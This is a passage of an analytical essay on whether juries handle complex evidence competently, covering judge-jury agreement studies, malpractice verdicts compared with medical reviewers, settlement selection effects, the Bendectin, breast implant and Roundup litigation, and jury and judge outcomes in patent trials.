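Agreement appeared lower only in the thirteen trials that judges considered highly complex. That is too few trials to be conclusive, since the result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 25% to 80%. In the sixteen trials that juries considered highly complex, agreement was as high as usual.

These findings are weaker than they first appear, though defenders of the jury rely heavily on them. Hardly any of the trials were difficult. *Jury Research in America Its Past and Future* notes that the judges in the original survey rated almost all of their cases as easy to understand. In the newer survey, judges and jurors each put fewer than a tenth of the trials in the most difficult group. The trials were also all criminal, and few criminal trials involve anything like a dispute between toxicologists.

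It is less clear what Kalven and Zeisel found about difficulty in civil trials. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* credits them with the same result for personal injury cases, but *Jury Research in America* says that the civil data on this point were not available when it was written. They planned a second book, on civil juries, but never produced it. A later attempt to analyse the data failed partly because the codebook, which explained how the answers had been recorded, had been lost.

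Another objection, from Somin's *Jury Ignorance and Political Ignorance*, is that a large amount of evidence is not the same as difficult evidence. A trial with a dozen eyewitnesses takes a long time, but jurors need no special knowledge to decide which of them is telling the truth. A short environmental case may depend on a single piece of data that no juror can interpret. A study that measures complexity by the amount of evidence would classify the first case as complex and the second as simple.

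This is a good objection to some of the research, particularly the claim that juries cope well with long trials. It applies less to Eisenberg and colleagues, who asked people directly how complex the evidence was. But a judge who rates a case's complexity at six out of seven may still be thinking of the number of exhibits.

A judge may also find the science as hard as the jurors do. Suppose judge and jury are each right 90% of the time in easy cases and 60% of the time in hard ones. If their mistakes are independent, agreement should drop from 82% to 52%, which would show up in a large study. If both tend to believe the more persuasive expert, agreement could stay near 80% however hard the case is. The steady agreement rate is therefore evidence that judges and juries don't make many more independent mistakes in hard cases, but they could still be making the same mistakes.

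Kalven and Zeisel had another reason to think that jurors understood the evidence. When juries in criminal trials disagreed with the judge, they were almost always more lenient. Confused jurors would have erred in both directions, so the pattern suggested that juries understood the case but required more proof than judges did. The newer study supports this explanation. In cases where the jurors rated the evidence as middling, 37 juries acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and only 10 convicted when the judge would have acquitted.

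*Jury Research in America* points out that the argument doesn't carry over to civil trials, where the disagreements split evenly in both directions. By Kalven and Zeisel's own test, confusion could have produced that split, but so could close cases. The best argument that disagreement isn't a sign of misunderstanding therefore applies only to criminal juries, and most disputes between scientific experts arise in civil trials.

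### How good judges are as a benchmark

Somin thinks that agreement between judges and juries may sometimes reflect judges' ignorance as much as jurors' knowledge. Most American judges are generalists whose greater knowledge of law is little help with epidemiology, and few federal judges majored in science. In the experiments with flawed research, judges missed some of the same problems as mock jurors. A jury may even have an advantage, because one of its members may happen to be an engineer, as Diamond and Salerno observe.

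Legal training doesn't remove ordinary errors of reasoning either. Diamond and Salerno describe an experiment by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos, published in 1994, in which judges and jurors read about an injury blamed on a defective product. Those whose version included a damaging piece of evidence were more likely to find the company liable, even when they also read that the evidence was inadmissible. The evidence influenced judges as much as jurors. In another experiment, published in 2001, judges showed hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened. Learning how an appeals court had ruled changed how likely they thought that ruling had been.

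Hindsight bias matters in injury trials because the jury must decide whether a danger was foreseeable when everyone in the courtroom already knows that somebody got hurt. A judge who shares the bias will tend to agree with a jury influenced by it.

Judges have some advantages that these experiments leave out. Somin mentions that they can consult earlier decisions, that they usually have to explain their verdicts in writing, and that they may take more care because a higher court could overrule them. Writing out their reasons may also expose gaps in them. But the judges in the agreement studies did none of this. They ticked a box on a questionnaire about a case that someone else was deciding, so the studies compare a jury's real verdict with a judge's quick opinion. If the judges had needed to explain their verdicts in writing, they might have changed their view in some cases, both among the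 78% where they agreed with the jury and the 22% where they disagreed.

Judges seem fairly content with juries. *How Judges View Civil Juries* cites a 1987 survey in which state and federal judges had less confidence in civil juries when the case was complex, but most still rejected a proposal to limit the use of juries in highly technical and scientific cases.

Hans argues that the judge is the right comparison because a case that doesn't go to a jury goes to a judge, not to a panel of scientists. This is a sound reply to people who want to abolish civil juries, since abolition would change little if judges would decide most cases the same way. But comparing juries with judges doesn't show whether laypeople can tell which expert is right, because judges are usually laypeople in the experts' fields too.

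### Malpractice verdicts and medical reviewers

In medical malpractice trials, verdicts can be checked against the opinions of doctors, who know more about the subject than judges do. The jury has to decide whether a doctor's care fell below the standard of a competent doctor, and other doctors can review the records and answer the same question. If they don't work for either side, their opinions are the closest thing jury research has to a set of correct answers.

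Diamond and Salerno report that plaintiffs in state courts in 2005 won 51% of injury trials overall and 78% of those about animal attacks, but only 22.7% of malpractice trials, the lowest rate of any type of injury case. These overall results don't fit the suspicion that jurors can't follow the medicine and so award money out of pity, though critics of juries often use malpractice as their main example.

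Juries could find for only a quarter of plaintiffs and still choose the wrong quarter. Mark Taragin and colleagues examined this in 1992 using more than 8,000 closed claims against doctors insured by one company in New Jersey. The company had assessed whether it could defend each doctor's care. Patients received a payment in 21% of the claims rated defensible, 59% of the unclear ones and 91% of the indefensible ones. The outcomes thus followed the quality of care closely. But only about one claim in eight reached a jury verdict, so these percentages mostly describe what the company and the patients' lawyers agreed to.

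Neil Vidmar, a psychologist who studied malpractice juries in the 1990s, also found little support for the critics' claims. Somin quotes his conclusion that "anecdotes about the widespread malperformance of juries do not stand up to systematic data".

Philip Peters brought this research together in *Doctors & Juries* (2007). *Snapshot of Justice*, by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that defends civil juries, summarises his main finding as "negligence matters". Patients win more often when their evidence of negligence is stronger. In Peters's figures, doctors win 80% to 90% of the trials in which reviewers consider the patient's case weak, about 70% of the borderline ones, and about half of those in which reviewers consider it strong.

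When juries disagree with medical reviewers, they mostly excuse doctors whom the reviewers would have blamed. The burden of proof explains part of this, since the patient loses if the jury finds both sides' experts equally convincing. Peters also concluded that doctors and their hired experts are better than patients and theirs at persuading juries to disagree with the reviewers.

To illustrate these figures, suppose reviewers consider the patient's case weak in 80 of 100 malpractice trials and strong in the other 20. Juries find for the doctor in 68 of the weak cases (85%) and 10 of the strong ones. Patients win the remaining 22 trials, close to the national rate. Juries agree with the reviewers in 78 trials, made up of the 68 weak cases that patients lose and the 10 strong cases that they win.

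This agreement is limited evidence of competence, because most of the cases were weak and juries usually find for the defendant. A jury that always found for the doctor would agree with the reviewers in 80 cases. The difference between the two groups of cases is better evidence. Patients won 50% of the strong cases and 15% of the weak ones, so the juries were clearly responding to something that the reviewers also saw. In the terms used for mock jurors, real malpractice juries are sensitive to the quality of the case and generally reluctant to blame doctors.

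The reviewers can also be wrong. Diamond and Salerno cite research from 1985 in which expert evaluators were more likely to consider care negligent when the patient had a more serious injury. The severity of an injury doesn't show that anyone was careless, so the experts may have shared the hindsight bias of judges and jurors. Reviewers also work from medical records and never hear the doctor cross-examined. And a jury can agree with them that the care was poor but still find for the doctor, because the patient must also prove that it caused the injury.

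### How settlement selects the cases juries see

Even if reviewers judged every case correctly, their reviews would give a misleading picture of juries, because the parties decide which cases reach a jury. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 762,000 injury, contract and property cases that state courts in the largest counties closed in the year to June 1992. The parties settled 470,000 of them. Juries decided 12,000, or about one in 64.

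That small group is not a random sample. When an insurer's reviewers say that a doctor made a serious mistake, the insurer usually pays, and no jury hears the case. The insurer is likely to go to trial only if it has some reason to expect to win, perhaps because the patient was already dying or the reviewers misread the records.

Suppose that reviewers consider 100 claims strong and are wrong about five of them. The insurer's lawyers spot the five mistakes, so it settles ninety claims and takes ten to trial, including those five. A jury that never erred would find for the doctor in five of the ten trials, and a researcher would report, as Peters did, that doctors win half of the strong cases at trial.

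The example shows only that the 50% figure is compatible with anything from excellent juries to ones that are far too lenient with doctors. Selection affects weak claims too. Patients' lawyers usually earn nothing from a lost case, so they will drop most weak claims. The ones that reach trial are therefore probably stronger than the reviewers believed, and some of the patients who won them may have deserved to.

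Selection also undermines comparisons of plaintiffs' win rates before judges and juries. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy, malpractice plaintiffs won half of the trials that judges decided and 22.7% of those that juries decided. The gap doesn't show that judges favor patients more than juries do, because juries decide nearly all malpractice trials and the few that go to a judge may be unusual in ways the figures don't record. The same problem affects comparisons of patent owners' win rates before judges and juries.

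For similar reasons, a win rate near 50% does not prove impartiality. Diamond and Salerno explain that if juries favoured plaintiffs, defendants would learn to expect it and settle all but the cases in which the evidence strongly favoured them. Plaintiffs might then win only about half of the trials, despite the bias. Kalven and Zeisel's method avoids this problem because judge and jury consider the same case.

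Selection makes another study of malpractice claims easy to misread. In 2006 David Studdert and colleagues analysed 1,452 closed claims from insurers across the United States. Physicians reviewed each claim and judged whether a medical error had caused the injury. The outcome matched the physicians' judgement in 73% of claims. In 16% the patient received nothing despite an error, and in 10% the patient received money without one.

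Diamond and Salerno present these as jury decisions and conclude that juries err more often in favour of the doctor than the patient. But trial verdicts settled only about 15% of the claims. The rest ended when the patient gave up or the two sides agreed on a sum, so the 73% mainly measures how well insurers and lawyers sort claims.

We can learn almost nothing about the accuracy of the verdicts from the overall figure. It could have arisen if every verdict had matched the reviewers' judgement and 68% of the remaining claims had too, or if no verdict had matched and 86% of the remaining claims had.

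The study is more informative about selection itself. Patients won damages in 21% of the verdicts but received money in 61% of the claims resolved out of court. We would expect this difference if insurers pay most of the patients with good cases and go to trial against the others. Juries may still influence those settlements, since both sides consider what a jury would do when they bargain. An insurer that expected verdicts to be random would have less reason to pay more often when its doctor was at fault.

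## Toxic injury trials and the science that came later

Medical reviewers who judge whether a doctor was careless work from much the same records as the experts in court. Some toxic injury verdicts can be checked more independently, because scientists kept studying the substance after the trials. Jurors in these trials must also use a finding about thousands of people to reach a conclusion about one person, which most malpractice trials don't require.

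### From a relative risk to one plaintiff

Epidemiologists often report their findings as a relative risk, the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 25 of every 10,000 printers who used a solvent developed kidney disease, compared with 10 of every 10,000 who didn't use it, the relative risk is 2.5. By the same reasoning as in the earlier solvent examples, the solvent accounts for fifteen of the 25 cases, or 60%. The general formula for this share is:

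(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

| Relative risk | Share of exposed cases that the substance accounts for |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 80% |

A plaintiff with no other evidence therefore needs a relative risk above 2 to meet the preponderance standard. In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court accepted this reasoning but declined to make the number a rigid test.

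The formula assumes the relative risk is known, but any study's estimate is uncertain. If the researchers compared 10,000 exposed printers with 10,000 others, the results are compatible with a true relative risk anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.2, so the chance that the solvent caused a sick printer's illness could be anywhere from 17% to 81%. That range accounts only for random variation. If the solvent users were also older, as in Daniel's case, the true figure could be lower still.

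A relative risk is also an average. Suppose half of the exposed printers used the solvent heavily and had four times the normal risk, while the other half used it lightly and had no extra risk. The average is still 2.5, but the chance that the solvent was the cause is 75% for a heavy user and zero for a light one. Jurors need to know which group the plaintiff resembles, but many studies include too few people to separate the groups reliably.

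The formula counts only extra cases, so it can miss people whom a substance harmed. A solvent might cause no extra cases of a disease but bring it on ten years early in people who would have developed it anyway. A study that followed printers for their whole lives would find the disease equally common among those who used the solvent and those who didn't. The relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give zero, even though every sick printer who used the solvent lost ten healthy years.

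### The Bendectin verdicts

The lawsuits over Bendectin, the anti-nausea drug in *Daubert*, provide the clearest comparison between juries and science because researchers studied the drug so heavily. Gross explains that the studies were comparatively quick because a birth defect is apparent within nine months of the mother taking a drug, while a cancer may take decades to appear. The lawsuits also encouraged research. The law professor Joseph Sanders traces in one article how the science and the cases evolved together.

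By 1985 researchers had published thirty-seven epidemiological studies of Bendectin and birth defects, and one more appeared in 1989. None concluded that the drug causes birth defects. Six reported some relationship between the drug and one or more kinds of defect, but their authors thought the evidence too weak to show that it was the cause.

The plaintiffs' experts in *Daubert* relied largely on comparisons between the drug's chemical structure and those of known toxins, and on experiments on cells and animals. Such evidence can justify suspicion of a drug that nobody has studied in people, but it counts for much less against dozens of studies of mothers and babies. One expert also reanalysed the published human data and claimed to find a statistically significant link, but he never published his analysis.

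Juries disagreed about Bendectin from the start. The first case ended in 1981 with a verdict for the manufacturer, Merrell. In 1983 a jury in Washington awarded $750,000 to the plaintiff in *Oxendine*. In 1985 a federal judge in Ohio had a single jury decide 818 cases together. He first asked the jury whether the plaintiffs had shown that the drug causes birth defects at all. The jury found that they had not, which ended all 818 cases.

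Gross counts about twenty-four trials and retrials after that one. Merrell won fourteen and the plaintiffs won seven. Two juries could not agree, and one trial ended in a mistrial. When he wrote in 1996, courts had reversed five of the seven verdicts for plaintiffs, and the other two were under appeal.

Juries found for the plaintiff in seven of the twenty-one trials. If they had gone wrong in only one trial in twenty, we would expect about one such verdict. Nearly all of the science was already in print at the time, so the juries can't be excused on the ground that it came later. Their verdicts for plaintiffs seem to have been neither true nor competent, at least if we judge them against everything scientists had published.

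Sanders (1993) read the transcripts of six Bendectin trials to find out why verdicts departed from scientific opinion. He concluded that a trial cannot adequately convey the weight of that opinion to a lay jury. For example, one witness might describe deformed rabbits and another a survey of mothers, and each would seem to be a qualified scientist with a relevant study. Jurors would have to work out for themselves that the survey should count for far more, and that dozens of other surveys agree with it. Sanders favoured reforms that would help jurors understand the evidence, so he was criticising trials more than jurors.

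*Havner* was one of the last of these trials. In 1991 a Texas jury awarded millions of dollars to the family of a girl born with fingers missing from one hand. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the verdict six years later, in the decision that discussed a relative risk above 2. By then, several federal appeals courts had reached similar results, ruling that the plaintiffs' expert evidence was inadmissible or too weak.

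Gross agrees with those courts' conclusions about Bendectin but not with their methods. He thinks some of them excluded testimony as unreliable when their real objection was that it was wrong. He contrasts two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington. In a case about the weedkiller paraquat, the court upheld a verdict based on the opinions of two doctors who had treated the victim, because scientists had barely studied whether the chemical caused his lung disease. In a Bendectin case, the evidence for the verdict was no weaker, but the court agreed with the trial judge's decision to set it aside because scientists had studied that question thoroughly. Under this approach, juries have the most freedom to decide scientific questions when the least is known about them.

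Later evidence has supported the drug. Merrell withdrew it in 1983, and the rate of birth defects did not change, according to Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), a post on a legal blog that usually favours defendants. How much this proves depends on how many women took the drug. The post says that for several years roughly half of all pregnant women did, while Gross says the share was perhaps as high as a quarter. If a quarter took it and it doubled their risk, the overall rate should have fallen by 20% after the withdrawal. If it raised their risk by only a fifth, the fall would have been under 5%, which is easy to miss. An increase in one rare defect would be even harder to see in the overall rate. The unchanged rate is therefore good evidence against a large effect on birth defects in general, but the epidemiological studies are better evidence on particular defects.

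In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of an antihistamine and vitamin B6, under a new name, to treat nausea in pregnancy.

### Breast implants and the court's own scientists

The lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course, except that a judge eventually brought in scientists whom neither side had chosen. According to LSU, the plaintiffs' experts said that silicone causes autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks its own tissues, while the manufacturers' experts said that women with implants had it no more often than other women.

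In 1991 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, who blamed her autoimmune illness on implants made by Dow Corning. Other women won large sums, though some juries found for the manufacturers. In 1994 manufacturers agreed to a settlement worth more than $4 billion, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy the following year.

In 1996 Sam Pointer, the judge who coordinated the federal cases, appointed a panel of four independent specialists in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology. They reported two years later that the research did not support a link between implants and autoimmune or similar diseases. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, also found no convincing evidence that implants cause disease in the rest of the body, although it found that they often rupture, harden or need further surgery.

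The Hopkins jury had much less evidence than the juries in most Bendectin trials, because the first large epidemiological studies of implants did not appear until 1994, after the trial. A lack of research should normally count against the plaintiff, who has to prove causation, but Hopkins had experts who testified that the implants had made her ill. The verdict in her favor may therefore have been a reasonable response to poor evidence, even though later research contradicts it.

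The jury also found that Dow Corning had committed fraud. Jurors who are angry that a company hid problems with its product may find it easier to believe that the product caused an illness, even if it did not. The verdict doesn't show whether that happened here.

The panel also did not establish that implants are safe in every respect. Scientists have since linked textured implants to a rare lymphoma, but the juries and the panel were asked about a different disease.

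### Lempert's defence of the jurors

Later research can settle whether a drug causes birth defects, but not whether a company stole a trade secret or polluted a particular well. In *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, Lempert (1993) assessed disputes like these using his own judgement and detailed accounts of the thirteen trials, which included cases about junk bonds, antitrust law and trade secrets as well as toxic injury. He found all but two of the verdicts defensible. According to Hans, he concluded that jurors usually understood enough to decide rationally, even when they had not mastered all of the science.

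He defends the jurors in the other two trials by blaming the lawyers and a verdict form, and this defence works well for the asbestos case. The plaintiffs had different degrees of lung disease, but that fits the theory that they were all getting worse and had reached different stages. No witness disputed the theory, so even a very intelligent juror had no reason to doubt it.

The groundwater case against W. R. Grace and Beatrice is a harder test. Families in Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed the companies for polluting two town wells with industrial solvents and causing eight cases of leukaemia. Judge Walter Skinner split the trial into parts. The jurors would first decide whether the companies had polluted the wells, and would consider the leukaemia only if the answer was yes.

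For *Contaminated Verdict*, a legal magazine article, Pacelle (1986) interviewed five of the six jurors. They had listened to months of testimony, much of it about how water moves underground, and then received a form with four questions about each company. They cleared Beatrice on the first question and found that Grace had polluted the wells through negligence. Asked when Grace's chemicals had first contributed substantially to the pollution, they wrote "not determined". The last question, which was convolutedly worded, was when Grace's negligence had first caused that contribution. The jurors thought it meant the date by which Grace had dumped enough to pollute the wells eventually, and answered September 1973.

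Because the two answers conflicted, Skinner ordered a new trial. Grace then settled for about $8 million. Before the first trial, the families had proposed a settlement that defence lawyers valued at $400 million.

The form was bad, but a better one would not have saved the verdict. The jurors told Pacelle that if they had understood the last question, they would have written "not determined" again. The families' own lawyer conceded that two such answers would have allowed the judge to rule for Grace. The jurors had failed to determine how long the chemicals took to reach the wells, which one of the families' experts put at about three years and Grace put at roughly twenty-five. Pacelle argues that the testimony was not too complicated for the jury, yet he reports that many jurors found it nearly impossible to believe one expert over another.

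The jurors' uncertainty doesn't make them incompetent. Nobody could watch the chemicals travel underground, and a juror who can't tell how long they took to reach the wells should say so. The jurors' answers about the pollution were also more coherent than they look. Only chemicals dumped after October 1964 counted, and the wells closed in May 1979. If the chemicals took twenty-five years to reach the wells, as Grace estimated, none of them could have arrived in time. To find against Grace, the jurors had to reject that estimate, but they did not have to accept the families' estimate of three years. They could reasonably believe that the chemicals took less than about fourteen and a half years, which was enough, without being able to name a date.

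The way the jurors reached agreement is more worrying. They were split three to three over Grace for a week, and began to change their minds only after the foreman said he would soon have to leave for heart surgery. He then listed the evidence for and against each company and asked every juror to argue against their own position. That exercise may have improved their reasoning, but the deadline may have done as much to bring about agreement.

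Michael Keating, who led Grace's defence, later called the jurors "virtually clueless" about how to decide the case and described their verdict as a compromise. He was not a neutral judge of this, because he and Beatrice's lawyer had persuaded Skinner to ask the jury several questions about each company, while the families' lawyer had wanted one simple question. Harvard University's *The Argument Against Polyfurcation of Complex Trials* instead blames the decision to split the trial, which left jurors to answer narrow questions without knowing the events behind them. But the large Bendectin trial was also split, and its jury had no such trouble with a single clear question about whether the drug caused birth defects.

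Lempert's defence is therefore convincing for the asbestos verdict but only partly convincing for Grace. It is also more about whether jurors are to blame for bad verdicts than about how accurate verdicts are. If lawyers often leave out crucial facts and judges often write confusing forms, juries will reach bad verdicts however able the jurors are.

### Roundup

Unlike the Bendectin trials, the Roundup trials concern a substance that scientific bodies still disagree about. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate, the weedkiller's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

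These bodies disagree partly because they ask different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer under some conditions, while the EPA also considers the amounts people actually encounter. But this difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because the European Union's chemicals agency asks a question closer to IARC's and still found that glyphosate does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen, as Világgazdaság's *Milliárd dolláros egyezség a glifozát-ügyben* (2026) reports.

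Jurors could easily misread IARC's "probably". The word describes the agency's confidence that a substance can cause cancer, not the size of the risk, so it doesn't mean that glyphosate probably caused a particular person's illness.

Edwin Hardeman, a Californian who had sprayed Roundup on his land for more than twenty years, took Monsanto to trial in 2019. He had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer that starts in white blood cells. Experts in the Roundup cases disputed rodent studies, studies of people with and without the disease, and pooled analyses, some of which Monsanto had sponsored. Monsanto pointed out that Hardeman had had hepatitis C, which raises the risk of this cancer.

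The human studies conflicted. A long-running US government study of more than 50,000 people licensed to apply pesticides had found no overall link between glyphosate and the disease. In a pooled analysis published in 2019, Luoping Zhang and colleagues estimated that the most heavily exposed people had a 41% higher risk. By the simple formula, a relative risk of 1.41 means a 29% chance that glyphosate caused a heavy user's illness, which is not enough for a plaintiff to win. Some smaller studies had found that the risk roughly doubled among heavy users, which would raise the chance to about 50%. To find for Hardeman, jurors had to accept the studies less favourable to Monsanto, or believe that something about his case made Roundup a more likely cause than the averages suggested.

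The jurors found for him. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had made them decide whether Roundup caused the cancer before they heard most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct, so anger at the company is a less likely explanation for the verdict than in the Hopkins case. Chhabria later called Monsanto's approach to safety "reprehensible", but wrote that "there is credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate". He reduced the award from about $80 million to $25 million. The Supreme Court let that judgment stand in 2022 (Capital Press, *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*).

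Other juries reached very different results. A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell $1.25 million, while Báo Quảng Ninh's *Bayer đạt thỏa thuận bồi thường 7,25 tỷ USD trong vụ kiện* mentions a Georgia verdict of $2.1 billion. Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, said in mid-2025 that it had won seventeen of the last twenty-five trials, though it chose where to start counting. Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS takes closer look at Roundup suits; Bayer encouraged* reports Bayer's figure and adds that the eight California trials had split evenly.

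In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Durnell. National Law Review's *SCOTUS* explains that federal law now blocks claims that a company should have printed a warning the EPA has not required, at least when the EPA has assessed the risk. Bayer's lawyer had argued that "a single Missouri jury" should not second-guess the agency, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). The ruling was about who may require a warning, and the Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

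The first Roundup trial after that ruling ended in a unanimous verdict for Monsanto in October 2026. The plaintiffs could no longer argue that the company had failed to warn them, so they relied on claims of defective design, fraud and negligence. On 20 November a Missouri court approved a nationwide settlement of up to $7.25 billion. RTTNews' *Court Approves Roundup Settlement As Bayers Advances Strategy To Contain Litigation* (2026) notes that the approval could still be appealed and that Bayer admitted no wrongdoing.

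The settlement also doesn't require people to show that Roundup more likely than not caused their cancer, which is the question juries had to answer. Average payments range from about $10,000 to $165,000, depending on a person's exposure, age at diagnosis and severity of illness.

The science was still unsettled at the end of 2026. Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026), a law firm's article worded in Bayer's favour, says that virtually all authoritative bodies reject the link between glyphosate and cancer. It also reports that the EPA is updating its assessment to include newer research, particularly studies of people. Most regulators therefore support Bayer's position, but we can't yet check the Roundup verdicts against an agreed answer, as we can for Bendectin.

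### Whether opposite verdicts show error

Gross thinks that inconsistent Bendectin verdicts prove some juries wrong. In one sense he is right, because the drug either causes birth defects or doesn't. But a verdict for the company means only that the plaintiff failed to prove the claim, so we can't tell from the conflict alone which juries were wrong, though we can from the epidemiological studies.

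Juries can reach opposite verdicts on Roundup without any of them being wrong. One plaintiff may have sprayed it every week for decades and another only a few times a year. Some plaintiffs had other risk factors, and different juries heard different experts. Even if glyphosate causes lymphoma in heavy users, a jury could rightly reject a light user's claim.

Jurors can disagree even when they see identical evidence. Stier, in *Jackpot Justice* (2007), describes an experiment in which jurors watched the same videotaped trial over a defective product, and 51% sided with the plaintiff. He quotes Michael Saks and Peter Blanck, who call every verdict "merely a sample from the large population of potential verdicts". In a case that close, the winner depends partly on which jury hears it. Even if every juror understood the evidence, the losing side may feel that the result was arbitrary, as Brewer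 argued.

Stier, who once represented a tobacco company, worries most about courts that apply one jury's answer to many people. In a Florida case, six jurors ruled against the tobacco industry on behalf of about 700,000 smokers, although most earlier Florida juries whose verdicts survived appeal had rejected such claims. His concern applies whichever side benefits. The single jury that decided 818 Bendectin cases agreed with the science, but a third of the later verdicts did not, so trying the cases together carried a considerable risk of getting all 818 wrong.

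The share of verdicts each side wins is also a poor guide to how settled the science is. Merrell won 67% of the later Bendectin verdicts, and Bayer won 68% of the Roundup trials it counted. Yet the research on Bendectin pointed overwhelmingly one way, while the judge in *Hardeman* saw credible evidence on both sides about Roundup. The similarity in win rates is partly a coincidence, since the parties chose which cases to try and Bayer chose which trials to count.

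## Patent trials and the claim that some cases are too technical for juries

Jurors in toxic injury trials at least know something about illness, but in a patent trial they may have to compare two computer chips or two ways of copying DNA. Moore (2000), in *Judges, Juries, and Patent Cases*, asked forty-seven chief patent lawyers at large companies how confident they were, on a scale from one to ten, that juries can understand the technology. The average was 3.7 for juries and only 5.6 for judges. Some judges have ruled that the Constitution forbids juries in the most complex cases.

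### What a patent jury decides

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. It ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what the patent covers. When the owner sues, the jury usually decides whether the defendant's product infringes the patent, meaning that it has every feature a claim describes. The owner must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence.

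The defendant often replies that the patent is invalid, perhaps because the invention was not new or would have been obvious to a skilled engineer at the time. To judge obviousness, jurors have to imagine what engineers knew years earlier, after an inventor has explained the answer to them, which invites hindsight bias. Because a Patent Office examiner has already approved the patent, the defendant must prove invalidity by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence. If the owner wins, the jury sets the damages. It may also decide whether the defendant infringed wilfully, and if so, the judge can increase the damages to as much as three times the jury's figure.

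Whether a product infringes a patent can depend on the meaning of one word. Herbert Markman patented a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's and sued the company Westview for infringement. Venable's *Patent Claim Construction After Markman* (2002) explains that Westview's system tracked invoices instead of clothes, so the parties argued over the word "inventory" in the patent. The jury found infringement, but the trial judge overrode the verdict because he read "inventory" as including the clothes themselves.

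In *Markman v. Westview Instruments*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1996) held that only the judge may interpret a patent claim, even when experts disagree about a technical term in it. The Court noted that early English and American judges had interpreted patents themselves. It also thought that judges' training makes them better at reading legal documents, and that juries in different trials could give the same patent different meanings. None of these reasons depends on judges understanding technology better than jurors do. Juries still decide whether a product matches the claim as the judge has interpreted it, and experts often disagree about that too.

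### How juries and judges decide patent cases

Juries heard 2.5% of patent trials in 1940 and 59% of those from 1997 to 1999. Moore, then a law professor and later a judge on the federal appeals court for patent cases, collected data on every patent trial that ended between 1983 and 1999. Juries decided 533 of them and judges 676.

| Outcome | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Patent holder won the case | 68% | 51% |
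| Patent valid | 71% | 64% |
| Patent enforceable | 75% | 72% |
| Patent infringed | 71% | 59% |
| Infringement wilful | 71% | 53% |
| Appealed issues reversed | 22% | 22% |

In a later study of eleven years of patent trials, *Rush to Judgment?* (2013), Lemley, Kendall and Martin also found that juries favoured patent holders more than judges did. To their surprise, the length of a trial made no difference to who won. RPX, a firm that sells patent services to companies, reports in *How Fair Are Jury Verdicts?* (2018) that plaintiffs had won six in ten patent jury trials since 2013.

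The parties influence whether a judge or a jury decides a case, so the gap between juries and judges doesn't prove that juries are biased. Either side can usually demand a jury when the patent holder wants damages, so in most trials before a judge, neither side wanted a jury. Moore estimates that a patent holder with an even chance of winning before a judge would have a 65% chance before a jury in an identical case. But her calculation adjusts only for the year and for which side sued, not for the strength of the evidence, so the cases she compared may be far from identical.

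Settlements also complicate the comparison because, as in injury cases, they can hide a bias that both sides expect. The remaining gap may mean that lawyers underestimate how much juries favour patent holders, or that juries and judges hear different kinds of case.

Even a real difference between judges and juries would not show which is right. Lemley, Li and Urban (2014) report in *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?* that judges with more patent experience find infringement less often, though they are no more likely to find a patent invalid. If experience makes judges more accurate, this suggests that beginners, including jurors, find infringement too readily. But experience could also make judges more cynical about patent holders, and so too hard on them.

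Two of Moore's other findings give more reason to worry about juries. When a jury decided both validity and infringement for the same patent, it found for the same side on both 86% of the time, compared with 74% for judges. Moore suggests that juries may be choosing a winner instead of deciding each issue separately. But juries' general tendency to side with patent holders could account for about half of the gap. If juries and judges had decided the two issues independently, at the rates in the table, juries would have found for the same side on both 59% of the time and judges 53%.

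Patent holders also did better before juries when they had started the lawsuit. A company that expects an accusation of infringement can sue first and ask the court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. Patent holders won 68% of their claims before juries when they had sued and 38% when the accused company had, but who sued made almost no difference before judges. Stronger cases among the accused companies that sued first probably don't explain the gap, because judges would then have ruled for those companies more often too. Jurors may see whoever sues as the victim, though the accused company also gains by choosing the court and the timing.

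### What equal reversal rates show

The appeals court reversed 22% of the issues it reviewed from jury trials and the same share from trials before judges. Moore warns against concluding from this that juries are as accurate as judges.

An appeals court upholds a jury's findings of fact if the evidence could reasonably support them, so a wrong but reasonable verdict survives. It also defers to the findings of a judge who decides a case without a jury, but the judge has to explain them in writing, which gives the losing side specific mistakes to attack. A jury may simply answer "yes" when asked whether the defendant proved that an invention was obvious. The appeals court then presumes that the jury found every disputed fact in the winner's favour, and upholds those findings if there is enough evidence for them.

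Juries' mistakes are therefore probably harder to detect. Suppose juries were wrong on 44% of the appealed issues and the appeals court caught half of those mistakes, while judges were wrong on 27.5% and the court caught 80%. Both reversal rates would be 22%.

The losing side also chooses whether to appeal. Parties appealed 58% of the judges' decisions but 43% of the jury verdicts, perhaps because they thought verdicts were harder to overturn. Equal reversal rates are still evidence against the harshest critics' view, because they suggest that juries don't often reach verdicts that no reasonable person could defend. But they are weak evidence of which of two reasonable positions was correct.

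### Foreign companies before American juries

Moore (2003), in *Xenophobia in American Courts*, examined whether juries favour American companies. In patent cases between American and foreign parties that ended in 1999 and 2000, the American side won 64% of jury decisions, while the foreign side won 56% of decisions by judges.

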